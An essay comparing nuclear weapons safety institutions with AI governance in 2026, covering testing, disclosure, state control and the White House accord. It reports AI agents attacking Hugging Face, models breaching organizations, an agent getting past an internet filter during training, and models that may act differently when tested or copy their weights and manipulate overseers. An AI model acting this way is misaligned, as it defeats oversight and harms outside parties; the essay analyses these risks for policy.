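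Testing an AI system is also harder than testing a weapon. Sandia's engineers could burn a circuit board and expect another board of the same kind to char much as it did in a real fire. An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Matthew Bunn saw the same problem with mock attacks on human guards. The physicists on the Drell panel did not think anyone could confirm a one-in-a-million risk even for bombs, whose physics they understood. Nobody has a better way to confirm such a risk for an AI system whose training keeps changing what it can do.

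The consequences also differ. An accidental nuclear explosion would be terrible, but the bomb would be gone afterwards. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its weights to computers outside its developer's control, manipulate its overseers, or speed up AI research until they could no longer follow it. She considers loss of control over systems more powerful than people irreversible. If she is right, designers could not rely on learning from the first serious failure.

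AI companies have one advantage over the bomb designers because they can run the same model thousands of times and record what it does, which is how METR could count the messages. They can automatically collect the kind of exposure record that Sandia's engineers lacked and use it to calculate how often their systems misbehave under given conditions. Outsiders can do this only if the companies share their logs.

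The nuclear record's lessons for AI are mostly about organizations. An agent with network access and little supervision is more useful than one that has to ask for permission, just as a bomber with assembled weapons was more useful than one that had to wait for its nuclear cores. Restricting the agent's access and autonomy is probably the surest safeguard, but a company will be reluctant to do it because that makes the agent less useful. The company also tests its own product and decides which failures count as serious, as the armed services did.

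### Should the state take over?

Some people propose putting advanced AI under government control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. The strongest argument for this is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing model weights. A single project could also stop American companies from racing one another, and one chain of command could halt the work.

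Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. She proposes seven features that a government project would need to be safe: channels for passing information upward, rules for pausing, an oversight board, audits and risk monitoring, a group to follow foreign projects and plan for crises, a program to develop ways to verify treaties, and limits on using AI to do AI research.

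Several of the safeguards Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have helped Sandia's engineers. Robert Peurifoy wrote to the Energy Department about the SRAM missile and got no answer. She wants a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints, not just receive them, with a representative to speak for each complainant so that they can stay anonymous. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. Under her proposal, Congress would also give the board legal power to block the training of a new model, and separate groups would measure and manage the risk. Staff would have to report dangerous abilities well before these reached the level that would stop the project.

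Her model for emergencies, CRITIC, is less apt. CRITIC is a government system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster channel might have helped at Damascus, but it would not have helped with the SRAM, because the officials who received the warning did not want to act on it.

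The hardest of her recommendations to follow may be her general principle that leaders should keep the option of giving up the race if they find that they cannot build AGI safely. The government would have founded the project to win that race, and the project's staff, budget and prestige would depend on continuing. Like the officials who kept the SRAM on alert, the project's leaders might be slow to stop when their own engineers told them to, even if they protected the weights well from thieves.

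Classifying AI research would be a more limited form of state control. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the government could classify it on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. The paper compares advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and computer chips to fissile material.

In their best historical case, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld a measurement in 1940 showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured it too, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy may therefore have slowed a dangerous program. Other scholars in Hatz's review are more doubtful. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the wartime Manhattan Project's security, and he expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy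 can also make an organization's own deliberations much worse.

The Constitution is another obstacle. American courts call a ban on publishing research a classic prior restraint and presume it to be unlawful. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the policy might depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is such a threat.

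If the government won that case, the law would probably cover safety studies too, as it did at Sandia, because a serious study of how a model gets around its controls has to describe both. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, METR would have needed clearances to investigate the Hugging Face attack and permission to publish what it found. Mark and Scher say nuclear secrecy may have helped keep bombs away from terrorists, which is a real benefit, but secrecy did nothing to prevent accidents.

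They also consider approval regulation as an alternative, in which a company must show that a model is safe before the government lets the company train or release it. This would leave the research open and put the burden of proof on the developer, where the House Armed Services Committee's 1990 report wanted it for nuclear weapons. They expect this approach to raise fewer constitutional problems, but fear that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

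Leicht's newsletter essay *Locked Down* describes security hawks who cannot accept powerful AI in everyone's hands, and opponents who find government control of a new technology illiberal and dangerous. The nuclear record gives both sides some support. No thief or terrorist is known to have acquired an American bomb, but the public did not learn what Sandia thought of the Goldsboro switch until 52 years after the accident.

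### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies have no secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act, so one might expect them to admit failures sooner than the nuclear weapons institutions did. They had several failures to disclose in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | July 30, from Anthropic |
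| OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter during training | September 20 | By September 25, from OpenAI |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly four days before OpenAI found, on July 20, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI published that report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published theirs.

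Anthropic's disclosure covered three breaches during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. The dates alone do not show whether Anthropic knew about the breaches during those months and did not disclose them. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

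In OpenAI's September case, an agent in a training run got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. That counts against a simple comparison with the SRAM, since OpenAI gave up some of its system's capabilities without being ordered to by anyone outside the company.

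These delays range from days to months, while the technical reports on Goldsboro took decades to come out. Outside investigators also got enough access to publish their own findings within weeks, which no independent expert could do after a Cold War accident.

But this comparison is too favorable to the companies. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it and was free to talk, much as the villagers of Palomares could see what had fallen on them. The Pentagon also moved faster when it could not hide an accident. It approved a news release on the Palomares bombs 44 days after the crash, and OpenAI's technical report came 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

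Companies face a harder test when a failure harms nobody outside the company. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails, or succeeds and does nothing, there is no victim to complain. Such events resemble the minor incidents that the armed services did not report to Sandia's engineers, who could have learned from them. The disclosures of 2026 show that AI companies can report quickly when outsiders have been hurt, but they do not show what share of their incidents the companies report.

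Companies also have their own reasons to stay silent. An embarrassing report may help a competitor, invite a lawsuit or lower the company's share price. It may also lead to restrictions on the company's next model, much as the military feared restrictions on its alert forces.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions earlier incidents at several of these companies as background. The one-page accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

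The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will run internal controls to monitor their models during training and use and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will make sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently. A committee of independent directors on each company's board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside assessor and see that problems get fixed.

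This is more than the weapons program had for much of the Cold War. The committee gives a worried engineer or auditor someone to go to above the managers responsible for the product. But none of the four commitments requires a company to report an incident to the government, the public or the other signatories. Incidents may come up when the signers meet to set standards and best practices, but the accord does not oblige anyone to raise them. A duty to report would have to come from some other law.

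The accord is also vague about the auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The Drell panel wanted its red teams to be able to appeal to cabinet secretaries, whereas an auditor under the accord can appeal to the board of the company that hired it.

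A further weakness is the scope of the audit. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended." Both bombs at Goldsboro would have passed that audit, because their safety features behaved normally even though one accident defeated nearly all of them. Auditors must also be free to assess whether the controls are good enough.

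The signers left room for something stronger, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The administration did not seem eager to do so. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thinks the accord went in the opposite direction, toward what Trump called "self-policing."

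### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the head of the country's intelligence agencies will lead it, and that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027.

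Putting an intelligence chief in charge looks like a step toward securitized ownership, though a small one so far, since the Force owns no models and the auditors do not report to it. An official used to handling secrets might be better able to protect the companies' weights, but also more inclined to classify what he learns about their failures. The list of groups to consult suggests more openness, though consulting them does not necessarily give them access to evidence.

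The Force also has two jobs that may conflict. Trump said its purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* adds that Clayton is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI is the administration's new name for AI). If an incident suggests that American companies should slow down, the same office will have to weigh the threat against America's lead, as the armed services weighed safety against readiness.

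The Justice Department set up its own task force in an October memorandum and announced it on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and be the department's main contact with the Force. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful purposes. Like a PAL, the task force is meant to stop the wrong people from using a powerful technology. That purpose applies less well to a system that escapes the control of a law-abiding company.

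By early December, the accord had some deadlines. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a meeting between the administration and AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The independent committee that oversees the teams is to meet by January 31, 2027, and judge whether the companies are keeping the accord. Under the accord, this is a committee of each company's own board, so directors would be judging their own company. Neither the accord nor the new deadlines require anyone to publish what the auditors or the directors find.
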